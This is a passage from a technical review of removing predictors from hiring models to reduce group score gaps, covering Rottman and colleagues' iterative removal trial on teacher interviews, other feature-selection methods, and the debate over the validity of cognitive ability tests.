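Rottman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with eight of the predictors from the teacher data. Their column headings for a predictor's part in the gap and its impact appear to be swapped. The printed ratios are correct only after swapping them back, and the column headed "Predictive Impact" contains negative numbers, which step 4 rules out. With the headings corrected, the first round looks like this for six of the eight predictors. The gap column combines the five pairs, and the first two columns of figures are multiplied by 10,000, as in the original.

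| Predictor | Part in the gap | Impact on scores | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 | 1.911 | 5.162 | 0.370 | Delete |
| 326 | 0.206 | 0.671 | 0.307 | Delete |
| 1199 | 16.745 | 70.231 | 0.238 | Keep |
| 2881 | 11.225 | 47.967 | 0.234 | Keep |
| 4033 | 5.322 | 36.978 | 0.144 | Keep |
| 64 | −0.154 | 1.277 | −0.121 | Keep |

Predictor 1199 adds almost nine times as much to the gap as predictor 525, but it remains after the first round because it also moves the scores about 14 times as much. The researchers had deleted it by the time 500 predictors were gone, although it had the largest impact of the eight.

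This ranking has some logic because the developer first deletes the predictors that widen the gap most for each point by which they move the scores. But a predictor can move the scores without making them more accurate. In their abstract, Rottman and colleagues describe deleting predictors that "simultaneously contribute to higher group differences and lower predictive validity", but the formula contains no test of the second condition. How well a predictor tracks the ratings can affect its rank only through the sign of its weight. As a result, the method can delete predictors that are strongly related to performance, which the researchers list as a drawback.

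A different measure of lost validity would have kept the size of the weight in the formula. If the predictors were uncorrelated and the regression had no penalty on large weights, deleting one would reduce the variance the model explains by (wⱼ × SDⱼ)². Dividing the predictor's contribution to the group gap by this amount gives the standardized difference divided by |wⱼ| × SDⱼ. Among predictors with equally large group differences, those with the least effect on the predictions would then be removed first. Words in real interviews overlap in meaning, so this would only approximate the true loss, but it would distinguish an important predictor from a trivial one.

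### What the trained model contributes

The developer mainly learns from the trained model whether each predictor widens or narrows the gap between groups. Suppose 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants use each of two words. One word has a weight of 0.05 and the other a weight of −0.05, so the first widens the Black–White gap by 0.005 points and the second narrows it by the same amount. A limit of 0.2 on d removes both words and, before retraining, leaves the gap unchanged. Iterative predictor removal deletes only the first word and narrows the gap by 0.005.

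Rottman and colleagues also tried ranking predictors by the absolute value of the ratio, which ignores direction. They found that this reduced group differences less, though they give no figures. With a single pair of groups, the absolute value reflects only the size of the standardized difference, so a developer could produce the same ranking before training any model. Their finding is therefore some evidence that taking direction into account helps reduce group differences.

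Retraining also changes the ranking, because deleting some predictors alters the weights of the others. Predictor 4033's impact rose from 36.978 at the start to 39.900 after 100 deletions and 50.069 after 500. Predictor 64 narrowed the gap at first and still did after 100 deletions, when its ratio was −0.118. After 500, its ratio was 0.102, so it now widened the gap and was due for deletion. Its weight had most likely changed from positive to negative. If the developer had deleted all 500 predictors at once using the first model's weights, they would not have noticed this change until afterwards.

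This procedure shares some weaknesses with the simpler screens. It tends to miss rare words, however large their weights, because their standardized differences are small. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best set of predictors to delete, because that would require comparing every possible combination, which is impossible with thousands of predictors.

### Preprocessing or inprocessing?

Rottman and colleagues call the method premodeling, their name for preprocessing, because it produces a shorter list of predictors before the final model is trained. A developer can use that list to train any kind of model, including one that wasn't used to choose the predictors.

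Hickman and colleagues class the method as inprocessing but don't apply the label consistently. Their table of methods lists predictor removal under the generation of training data, the stage they associate with preprocessing. In a footnote, they concede that selecting predictors could count as inprocessing, but say it involves decisions made before the final model is trained. The two categories are hard to separate because every inprocessing removal ends with training a final model on data from which predictors have already been removed.

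The formula for the ratio further reduces the distinction between selecting predictors before and during training. With one pair of groups, the trained model contributes only the signs of the weights to the ranking, and everything else comes from the raw data. But unlike a limit on d, iterative predictor removal requires a criterion, enough rated people to train a model, and confidence that the signs of its weights aren't due to chance.

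### The trial on teaching applicants

Rottman and colleagues randomly put 70% of the 32,989 applicants (23,091 people) in a training set and kept the other 30% (9,898) for testing. Only 13,518 applicants had performance ratings, so the researchers had roughly 9,500 rated people in the training set to estimate weights for 16,285 predictors, and about 4,000 in the test set to calculate r. The gaps appear to be based on everyone in the test set whose group the software could infer, judging by the width of their confidence intervals.

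To find a starting model, the researchers compared ridge regression with two related methods, lasso and elastic net. They tried each method with the word columns alone, the RoBERTa columns alone, and both together. For each combination, they repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the training set and checked the predictions on the remaining fifth. Ridge regression with both sets of columns predicted ratings best. On the test set it reached r = 0.556, slightly better than the 0.547 with words alone.

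They then deleted 100 predictors in each of 40 rounds, and stopped because further rounds no longer narrowed the gaps. By then, about a quarter of the predictors were gone. The results on the test set were as follows, with each gap in standard deviations:

| Predictors removed | Validity (r) | Black applicants below White | Latino below White | Asian below White | Aged 40 or over below younger | Gap by sex |
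|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.226 | 0.289 | 0.516 | Men 0.065 below women |
| 1,000 | 0.509 | 0.343 | 0.118* | 0.112 | 0.327 | Men 0.018 below women |
| 2,000 | 0.468 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.172 | Men 0.015 below women |
| 3,000 | 0.443 | 0.127 | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.097 | Men 0.023 below women |
| 4,000 | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.037 | Women 0.070 below men |

The figure with an asterisk is a correction. The paper prints 0.188, which is outside the 95% confidence interval it gives, 0.058 to 0.178. The middle of that interval is 0.118, so 0.188 is probably a typo. The interval for the same pair at 4,000 removals is also not centered on its estimate, probably because two digits are swapped.

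Removing predictors cut the Black–White gap by 88%, and the ethnic and age gaps that remained were all below 0.1. It also lowered r from 0.556 to 0.418, so the model explained 43% less of the variance in ratings. This loss is too large to be due to chance, as the 95% intervals for the two correlations (0.535 to 0.577 and 0.392 to 0.443) don't overlap. The final model still predicted ratings fairly well. Its r of 0.418 is about twice the figure Campion gives for mental ability tests before statistical corrections, though comparisons between such different studies are rough.

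The gap between men and women reversed. Men began 0.065 below women, and after 4,000 deletions women were 0.070 below men, with a confidence interval of 0.029 to 0.111. The weighting in step 6 probably allowed this, because the sex gap was so small from the start that a word's effect on it hardly counted next to its effect on the Black–White or age gap. A difference of 0.070 would rarely matter under the four-fifths rule, but an employer that watched only the largest gap could miss such a reversal.

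### Where an employer might stop

An employer can delete only some of the 4,000 predictors. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the Black–White gaps imply the adverse impact ratios below. The last column shows how much r fell for each 0.1 reduction in the gap from the previous row.

| Predictors removed | Ratio if 50% of White applicants pass | Ratio if 10% pass | Fall in r per 0.1 cut in the gap |
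|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.29 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.029 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.033 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.046 |

An employer that passes half of its White applicants would reach a ratio of 0.8 between 1,000 and 2,000 deletions, with r still around 0.48. An employer that takes only the top tenth would need slightly more than 3,000 deletions, with r at about 0.44. The loss in validity for each 0.1 reduction in the gap also grew steadily, and was nearly three times as large in the last thousand deletions as in the first.

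The earliest deletions reduced validity still less. After 100 deletions, r had fallen from 0.556 to 0.552, while the average of the five gaps had fallen from 0.343 to 0.313. After 500, r was 0.529 and the average gap was 0.237. At least in data like these, a developer can therefore reduce the gaps modestly with very little loss of validity.

### How far to trust the trial

The trial's strengths are that the applicants were competing for actual jobs, the criterion was a rating of their later work, and the test set was large. Rottman and colleagues also repeated the analysis, once with only the words and once with only the RoBERTa columns, and describe the results as similar.

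The organization had used human raters to evaluate the interviews, and the researchers analyzed the recordings afterwards, so these models did not affect who was hired. The researchers could therefore measure validity only among people who had passed the organization's selection process. The rating came from a single question, and the organization averaged the answers when a teacher had more than one.

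The test set also came from the same pool as the training set. Hickman and colleagues consider a single random split the least rigorous kind of test, partly because of sampling error, and prefer testing on people who apply later. Sampling error is a small problem with 4,000 rated people. A more serious problem is that applicants' language, the interview questions or the raters may change. A random split of one pool can't show whether the deletions would still help after such changes, or whether they would help at another organization.

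Errors in the inferred demographic data probably affected the results too. The software's reported accuracy was 99% for sex, 91% for age and 87% for ethnicity, and it couldn't classify about 7% of applicants. Rottman and colleagues think these errors made the initial gaps look smaller and the predictors responsible harder to find. They expect self-reported data would improve the results, but they didn't have any.

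The researchers all worked for HireVue and hadn't registered their analysis plan in advance. It isn't obvious that this favored removal, because they found that multipenalty optimization preserved more validity and recommended it instead. HireVue has since adopted it. A company that preferred multipenalty optimization had little reason to look for the best settings for removal, and the published results cover only one batch size. The researchers also reported that both methods had an unwelcome side effect, a growing tendency to overpredict ratings for the groups with lower average ratings.

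### Testing sets of predictors by training on them

A developer can also choose which predictors to keep based on the accuracy of the retrained model. Computer scientists call this a wrapper method because the selection is wrapped around the training. The developer trains a model on a set of predictors, measures the results, changes the set and repeats the process.

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, added fairness to this kind of search. They look for the set of predictors that maximizes:

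accuracy − unfairness weight × unfairness

Accuracy here is the AUROC for predicting the outcome, and the developer chooses the unfairness weight. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and an unfairness of 0.10 with a predictor, and 0.77 and 0.02 without it. At an unfairness weight of 0.25, the model with the predictor scores 0.775 (0.80 − 0.25 × 0.10) and the model without it scores 0.765. At a weight of 1, the scores are 0.70 with the predictor and 0.75 without it. A predictor that improves accuracy enough can therefore be kept despite a large group difference, which the ratio in iterative predictor removal doesn't allow for.

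Belitz and colleagues tested five weights between 0 and 4 for the unfairness penalty, six statistical definitions of unfairness, and four datasets, one of them simulated. The penalty reduced unfairness under the definition it used. Even though the search took accuracy into account directly, accuracy fell as unfairness fell, generally in proportion, and stayed the same where unfairness did.

Such searches are also slow. To delete 4,000 of the 16,285 predictors in the teacher data one at a time, a developer would have to retrain the model without each remaining predictor before every deletion. That would mean training about 57 million models, whereas Rottman and colleagues needed 41. Searching this way is realistic for a loan application with 20 predictors, but hardly for interview transcripts unless the developer tests predictors in large groups.

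One faster option is a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of predictors, keeps the most successful ones, and combines and alters them to produce new sets. *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) applies one to German credit data with 20 predictors. With all 20, a logistic regression was 75% accurate, and its rate of favorable predictions differed between groups by about 8 percentage points. With only the six predictors the search kept, the gap disappeared and accuracy fell to 70%.

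The result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that approved everyone would match it. About 70% of the borrowers in this dataset are good credit risks, so that model would also be 70% accurate, with no gap and the same F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of approved borrowers who are good risks with the share of good risks the model approves. The search may have found six predictors too weak to distinguish good risks from bad ones. The same thing seems to have happened with US census data, where the task was to identify people with high incomes. The gap disappeared, but F1 fell from 0.466 to 0.118, so the model could hardly have identified many of them.

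Developers also select predictors to try to meet requirements other than fairness, such as privacy and running time. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021) consider all three in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, and point out that it is difficult to choose predictors that satisfy several measures at once.

### Using explanations of individual scores

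Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, chose which predictors to remove using SHAP, which divides a trained model's score for each person into contributions from each predictor. They found 100 pairs of people who were as similar as possible but belonged to different groups, and flagged every predictor whose contributions showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. They then deleted all the flagged predictors and retrained the model once.

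On eight real datasets and one synthetic one, this procedure reduced group differences in outcomes as well as in contributions. Accuracy, the percentage of correct yes-or-no predictions, fell by 0.8 points on average, from 83.3% to 82.5%. The largest loss was 2.0 points, on the synthetic data, where the researchers deleted two of the four predictors.

Removing predictors would probably reduce accuracy more in hiring models than it did in this trial. The trial's models used sex or race as a predictor, which hiring models normally leave out, and on one of the credit datasets sex was the only predictor that the test flagged. Wang and colleagues also deliberately trained two of the models to produce larger gaps so that there would be something to repair, and removing the cause of an artificial gap reduces accuracy less than removing words that predict job performance.

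The flagged predictors also varied from run to run. On US census data, the test always flagged sex and relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife", but flagged working hours and race only some of the time. On another dataset, the number of flagged predictors averaged 5.5 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to examine each model separately, since different models rely on different predictors. An employer who repeats the procedure may therefore get a different list and have trouble explaining why a particular predictor was dropped.

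A simpler approach is to shuffle one predictor's values among people, score everyone again, and see how much the gap changes. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) develops such measures and describes measuring a predictor's influence on bias as rare compared with measuring its influence on performance. In a linear model, shuffling a predictor removes, on average, the same part of the gap as step 3 of iterative predictor removal. The developer could also use the shuffle to measure how much accuracy depends on the predictor. Dividing the change in the gap by the loss of accuracy would give a ratio that actually weighs group differences against usefulness.

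### The missing comparison with preprocessing

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the teacher trial, or a direct comparison of iterative predictor removal with preprocessing removal on the same data. The mock-interview study by Booth and colleagues is neither, because it removed predictors until a model could no longer predict gender, whereas Rottman and colleagues continued until the score gaps stopped shrinking. The two studies also used different people, predictors and criteria.

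Wang and colleagues came close to comparing the two methods, because they also screened the same kinds of data before training. They kept only predictors that were weakly correlated with sex or race. According to a related paper, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), the limit was a correlation of 0.10, or 0.20 on two datasets where every predictor exceeded 0.10. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a d of about 0.41. On the US census data, 10 predictors remained after screening, and men's and women's rates of favorable predictions differed by 8 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the unscreened model. But Wang and colleagues reported the loss of accuracy only for removal based on the trained model, so their results don't show which method loses less accuracy.

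Researchers could use the teacher data to settle, for at least one employer, whether removing predictors before training gives higher or lower validity than removing them using a trained model. Rottman and colleagues offer the anonymized predictors, demographics, ratings and code on request. A researcher could delete the predictors with the largest group differences (d) before training, continue until the Black–White gap fell to 0.073, and check whether validity (r) was above or below 0.418.

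## Why does removal cost validity, and when is the cost small?

In the teacher data, validity fell from 0.556 to 0.418 as Rottman and colleagues deleted predictors, but other models lose far less. The loss depends on how much a deleted predictor adds to the ones that remain, which can be very little even if groups differ greatly on it. A model with two predictors shows why.

### The validity and gap of a combined score

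Suppose a score adds up several predictors, each rescaled so that its standard deviation within groups is 1. Predictor i has a weight wᵢ, a validity rᵢ and a group difference dᵢ, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between predictors i and j. All the correlations are within groups. The combined score then has this validity and this group difference:

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ)

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ)

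Both formulas divide by the standard deviation of the combined score within groups. When predictors correlate weakly, their variations partly cancel out, so this standard deviation is small and the combined gap is larger than most people expect. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009) report in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* that many of their colleagues expect a d of about 0.5 from combining a predictor with a d of 1.0 and one with a d of 0. With equal weights and no correlation, the combined d is 1.0/√2, or 0.71. Adding a third, fourth and fifth predictor with no gap lowers it only to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. Two predictors that each have a d of 0.8 and correlate at 0.3 produce a combined d of 0.99, which is larger than either predictor's own.

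An employer therefore can't easily dilute a large gap by adding other predictors, and removal becomes tempting.

### A worked example

Predictor A has a validity of 0.4 and a group difference of 0.8. Predictor B has a validity of 0.3 and a group difference of 0.2. They correlate at 0.3 within groups. The weights that maximize validity are 0.341 for A and 0.198 for B, and the formulas give the following results. The adverse impact ratios assume bell curves with equal spread. The last column shows how many standard deviations above the group's average the top-scoring quarter of a single group would perform. This equals the validity multiplied by 1.27.

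| Predictors used | Validity (r) | Group difference (d) | Adverse impact ratio if 50% of higher-scoring group passes | Performance of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Dropping A gets the employer past the four-fifths rule at this cutoff, but the people hired perform about a third less far above average.

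Dropping B increases the standardized gap, d, even though the lower-scoring group does worse on B too. B accounts for 0.040 of the 0.312 points between the groups' average scores, so removing it cuts the gap in points by 13%. But removing B also cuts the spread of scores within each group by 23%. Since d is the gap in points divided by that spread, it rises.

Even a d of 0.2 doesn't guarantee an acceptable ratio. In an example from the same 2009 chapter, an employer hires 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to the lower-scoring group. The ratio falls below 0.8 about 88% of the time with a d of 0.5, 53% of the time with a d of 0.2, and 24% of the time with no difference between the groups.

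### What the predictor adds to the others

If the developer refits the weights after dropping predictor A, the loss is:

loss in r² = (rA − eA)² / (1 − sA)

Here eA is the validity A would have if it were related to the criterion only through the other predictors, and sA is the share of A's variance that the other predictors account for. In the example, eA is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and sA is also 0.09. The loss is 0.31²/0.91 = 0.106, so r² falls from 0.196 to 0.090 and r from 0.44 to 0.30.

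This formula does not include a predictor's group difference, so removing one predictor with a d of 0.8 may reduce validity substantially, while removing another with the same d may not reduce it at all. Removing predictor A does not reduce validity when rA equals eA, because the remaining predictors then already contain all of A's information about the criterion.

Removing a predictor usually lowers validity less when it correlates more strongly with the predictors that remain. Suppose predictors A and B each have a validity of 0.4. Dropping A lowers the overall validity by 0.166 if the two are uncorrelated, by 0.096 if they correlate at 0.3, and by 0.034 if they correlate at 0.7.

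The loss also shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. If k predictors all have the same validity v and all correlate with each other at c, their combined validity is v√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)). With v and c both at 0.3:

| Predictors at the start | Validity with all of them | Validity after dropping one | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.300 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.435 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.005 |
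| 20 | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.001 |

Dropping 25 predictors out of 100 would lower validity by only 0.002 under these assumptions. In the teacher data, dropping about a quarter of the predictors lowered it by 0.138. The loss was probably larger because those predictors weren't deleted at random. Words with similar meanings tend to show similar group differences, so a procedure that deletes a word because of its group difference will often also delete the synonyms that could have replaced it.

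### Why the groups differ on the predictor

The formulas so far concern differences between people in the same group. Researchers usually calculate validity across all groups together, so it also depends on whether the groups differ on the criterion. How much validity a developer loses by removing a predictor depends on why the groups differ on that predictor.

A group difference on a test may reflect a difference in job performance, as when one group has had less chance to acquire knowledge that the job requires. Removing the test then loses information about both individuals and groups.

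The difference may instead come from measurement bias in the predictor. Suppose a test marks one group down by 0.8 standard deviations regardless of skill, the groups are equal in size and perform equally well, and the test correlates at 0.4 with performance within each group. The correlation across both groups combined is 0.37, because the false gap adds noise. Removing the test closes the gap but loses the test's predictive value. Correcting the bias would also close the gap, and would raise the correlation to 0.40. A biased predictor can therefore still be quite useful, and removing it is a poor remedy if the developer knows how to fix the error.

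Bias in the criterion has stranger effects. Suppose that two groups of equal size perform equally well, but raters mark one of them 0.5 standard deviations too low. The model has one job-relevant predictor, which correlates at 0.4 with performance and shows no group difference, and a set of proxies that together reveal which group each applicant belongs to. Trained on the ratings, the model learns to subtract points from the group that raters mark down. Deleting the proxies has these effects:

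| | With the proxies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings (measured validity) | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with actual performance | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Group difference in scores (d) | 1.25 | 0 |

Removing the proxies has made the model better at identifying good workers, yet its measured validity has dropped by 0.07. The proxies had helped the model predict the raters' unfairness, which raised its measured validity because the ratings themselves were unfair.

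If instead the raters are accurate and the groups really do differ by 0.5 in performance, every figure in the first and last rows stays the same, but the fall from 0.46 to 0.39 is a real loss of accuracy. An employer with only the ratings can't tell these situations apart, however many people it has data on. It needs a second measure of the work that doesn't come from the same raters, such as sales, error counts or a graded sample of the job.

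The same question remains open for the teacher data. Given the gap of 0.444 between Black and White teachers' ratings, group membership alone would correlate with the ratings at about 0.22 if the two groups were equal in size, and at 0.13 if Black teachers made up a tenth of the combined total. Some of the validity that Rottman and colleagues lost may have come from information about group membership.

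### The usual candidate for removal

Cognitive ability tests, which measure reasoning and verbal or numerical skill, are the classic case because they show a larger Black–White score gap than the other common predictors.

Removing a predictor with a large group difference can shrink the overall gap a great deal. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, cite a 1996 study by Pulakos and Schmitt that compared a verbal ability test with three other measures: a structured interview, a situational judgment test, which asks people how they would handle problems at work, and biodata, a scored questionnaire about a person's background. The d was 1.03 for the verbal test alone, 0.63 for all four measures combined, and 0.23 for the three without the verbal test. If half of the higher-scoring group passed,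 the adverse impact ratio would be about 0.53 with all four measures and 0.82 without the verbal test.

Keeping the ability test and adding other predictors reduces the gap between groups less than removing the test does. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) examined many such combinations. The gap was substantially smaller than for an ability test alone, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

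For decades the objection to dropping the test was its validity. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of the evidence, cited more than 6,500 times, put it at 0.51, among the highest of any predictor. That figure included a large statistical correction for range restriction. Employers tend to hire people with higher scores, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants. This makes the correlation with performance weaker in a sample of employees than it would be among applicants. If employees' scores are only 0.67 times as spread out as applicants', the ratio behind the 0.51 estimate, the standard correction raises a correlation from 0.30 to 0.42.

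Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had been applying this correction too widely. About 80% of the studies pooled in the field's meta-analyses were of people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so the range of their scores should have been only slightly restricted. Researchers had still applied a correction estimated from studies of applicants. Without that correction, the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests was 0.31.

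Most other predictors lost validity too, but generally less. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list the old and new figures alongside the gaps, in which Black people score lower:

| Predictor | Older validity | Revised validity | Black–White difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
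| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

### Batteries with and without the test

How much validity is lost by removing a test depends partly on the other predictors, which may make up for its absence. In their 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues combined a cognitive ability test with biodata, a structured interview, and tests of integrity, conscientiousness and situational judgment. They report that giving the ability test zero weight lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older validity estimates, and from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones.

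However, the 0.46 looks too low. The older estimates gave a structured interview alone a validity of about 0.5, and a well-weighted combination that includes the interview can't predict worse than that. Dropping a predictor and refitting also can't lower r² by more than the square of that predictor's standardized weight, and the ability test's reported weight was 0.40. The other five predictors would therefore have kept a validity of at least 0.52, so under the older estimates, removing the test probably lowered validity by no more than 0.14. The revised estimates still cut that loss by more than half.

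A smaller battery shows where the change comes from. The top half of the table below uses older validities, gaps and correlations from the 2009 chapter by Sackett and colleagues, which covers four of these predictors: the ability test, the interview, biodata and conscientiousness. The bottom half uses the revised validities and gaps but keeps the older correlations, so it is approximate.

| Estimates | Predictors | Validity (r) | Black–White difference (d) | Ratio if 50% of White applicants pass | Ratio if 10% pass |
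|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | All four | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Older | Without ability test | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Revised | All four | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Revised | Without ability test | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Dropping the test lowers validity by 0.09 with the older values and by about 0.01 with the revised ones. In the revised case, the other three predictors imply a validity of 0.23 for the ability test (eA in the formula above), so a test with an actual validity of 0.31 adds little. Sackett and colleagues' loss of 0.05 came from a larger battery and updated correlations, which shows how much the loss depends on the overlap between predictors.

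Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, did the full analysis for six selection methods and concluded that leaving out cognitive ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity but substantially reduces adverse impact. Reaching an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 still requires giving up some validity, though less than researchers used to think. They argue that attention should shift to the other methods. The approximate figures above support this, since biodata accounts for more than half of the Black–White gap that remains after the ability test is removed.

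Some of this evidence concerns replacing the ability test more than removing it. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues also compared every combination of their predictors and found that those with and without an ability test had virtually the same average validity, as long as the number of predictors was the same. An employer who goes from six predictors to five loses whatever validity a replacement would have added.

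But removing every predictor with a sizable gap can sharply lower the performance of the people hired. In the 2009 chapter's example, an employer that hires the top quarter of applicants on all four predictors gets people who perform 0.80 standard deviations above average, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.37. If it keeps only the conscientiousness test, which has almost no gap, the ratio rises to 0.93 and the performance advantage falls to 0.28. Employers can also reduce a predictor's weight without dropping it. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2008), in *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation*, found that an ability test with a weight of 0.2 and an interview with a weight of 0.8 had both higher validity and less adverse impact than the ability test alone.

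### The case for the higher estimates

Several researchers think the revision went too far. If they are right, dropping the test costs more than these tables suggest.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the decision to leave studies of existing employees uncorrected, because range restriction can matter in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say this would happen only in the unusual case where the test correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used for hiring and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. In their formal reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they add that they support a correction whenever a study gives the information needed to make one. Many studies don't record how the employees were chosen.

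Another 2023 critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, notes that the spread of employees' scores is typically about 0.70 times the comparison group's on ability tests and about 0.90 times on personality traits. Leaving both uncorrected would therefore understate the validity of ability tests more. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a 1980 study of clerical jobs in which ability tests correlated with performance at 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of existing employees. If range restriction mattered only for applicants, the correlation in the applicant studies should have been clearly lower.

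Part of the disagreement is about the comparison group. The older estimate compared employees with the whole US workforce, but applicants for a particular job may vary less than the workforce does. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identify one source of overcorrection as using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools. Cucina and Hayes, however, cite earlier studies in which applicant pools were only slightly less varied than the workforce.

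Newer data support a low figure whichever side is right about the old studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. A larger correction would raise the 0.22, but it would have to more than triple the 0.16 to reach 0.51. If 0.22 is correct, the ability test adds nothing to the other three predictors in the approximate battery above.

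### Which kind of performance?

The most serious objection to the low estimates is that nearly all of them use supervisors' ratings of overall performance as the criterion. Cucina and Hayes argue that these ratings miss much of what ability contributes, especially technical knowledge, and that supervisors may be biased or may not see enough of the work.

Some older studies also gave workers hands-on tests, in which an observer watched them carry out real job tasks. In a reanalysis of these studies, ability correlated at 0.27 with ratings and 0.49 with hands-on performance, after correction for unreliable measurement but not for range restriction. In a large US Army project, ability correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, which combined hands-on tests, knowledge tests and ratings. Both Army correlations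 were corrected for range restriction.

Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests measure maximum performance, since people try hard while someone is watching, whereas employers usually care about what workers do over months. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so sharp. In the Army project, temperament and personality predicted technical proficiency with a validity of 0.26, better than they predicted the ratings, so effort and attitude seem to have affected the hands-on results too.

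The choice of criterion affects the estimated loss in validity from removing a predictor. In the approximate battery, if the ability test's validity were 0.49 instead of 0.31 and nothing else changed, dropping the test would lower the battery's validity by 0.08 instead of 0.01. This is only a rough indication, because the other predictors' validities would also change with the criterion. Still, an employer that hires aircraft mechanics and judges removal by supervisors' ratings may wrongly conclude that the test was dispensable. The example with unfair raters showed the opposite error, in which measured validity overstated the loss from removal.

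Cucina and Hayes also object that some of the substitutes are themselves measures of ability. In the studies they reanalyzed, ability and job knowledge tests correlated at 0.50. With a Black–White gap of 0.79 on ability, that overlap alone would produce a gap of about 0.40 on a job knowledge test, most of the 0.54 that researchers find. Dropping a predictor loses little validity when a substitute overlaps strongly with it, but if the overlap is in what the groups differ on, the substitute keeps much of the gap.

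The dispute over cognitive ability tests continues. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, called it premature to demote the tests. In September 2025, six researchers, including Kulikowski, Cucina, Hayes and Oh, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, in which they argued for continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

### Employers without good substitutes

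Averages across many studies apply to an employer only if the other predictors are available and work as well as usual. Sackett and colleagues list settings where this is not the case. Job knowledge tests and work samples suit only people who have already learned the job. Structured interviews take too much staff time to screen thousands of applicants, and biodata questionnaires need large samples to develop. Sackett and colleagues still consider ability tests the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, because ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn. However, nobody has yet rechecked the estimates of that relationship for the same overcorrection.

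The validity of the substitutes also varies. The revised validity of structured interviews averages 0.42, but the middle 80% of values across settings runs from 0.18 to 0.66. If an employer's interviews are at the bottom of that range, dropping the ability test from the approximate battery lowers validity from 0.44 to 0.40, a loss more than four times as large as with an average interview. An employer can't know how valid its interviews are without checking its own data.

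### Can machine learning make removal cheaper?

Landers, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *A simulation of the impacts of machine learning*, tested whether modern algorithms combine predictors better than ordinary regression does. If so, they might recover lost validity from the predictors that remain. The study simulated 1.2 billion people in validation studies, across 31,752 combinations of design and scoring choices for a selection system. For each combination, the researchers recorded validity, adverse impact and how many predictors the algorithm dropped.

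The most consistent benefit of machine learning was that it dropped predictors. When the inputs were scores on whole tests, it improved prediction on average only if the sample had fewer than about three people per test. For a battery of ten tests, that means fewer than about 30 employees, and few employers would build a model on so small a sample. Landers and colleagues therefore see little potential for machine learning in combining scores from established tests, and an employer that removes one shouldn't count on a better algorithm to make up for the lost validity.

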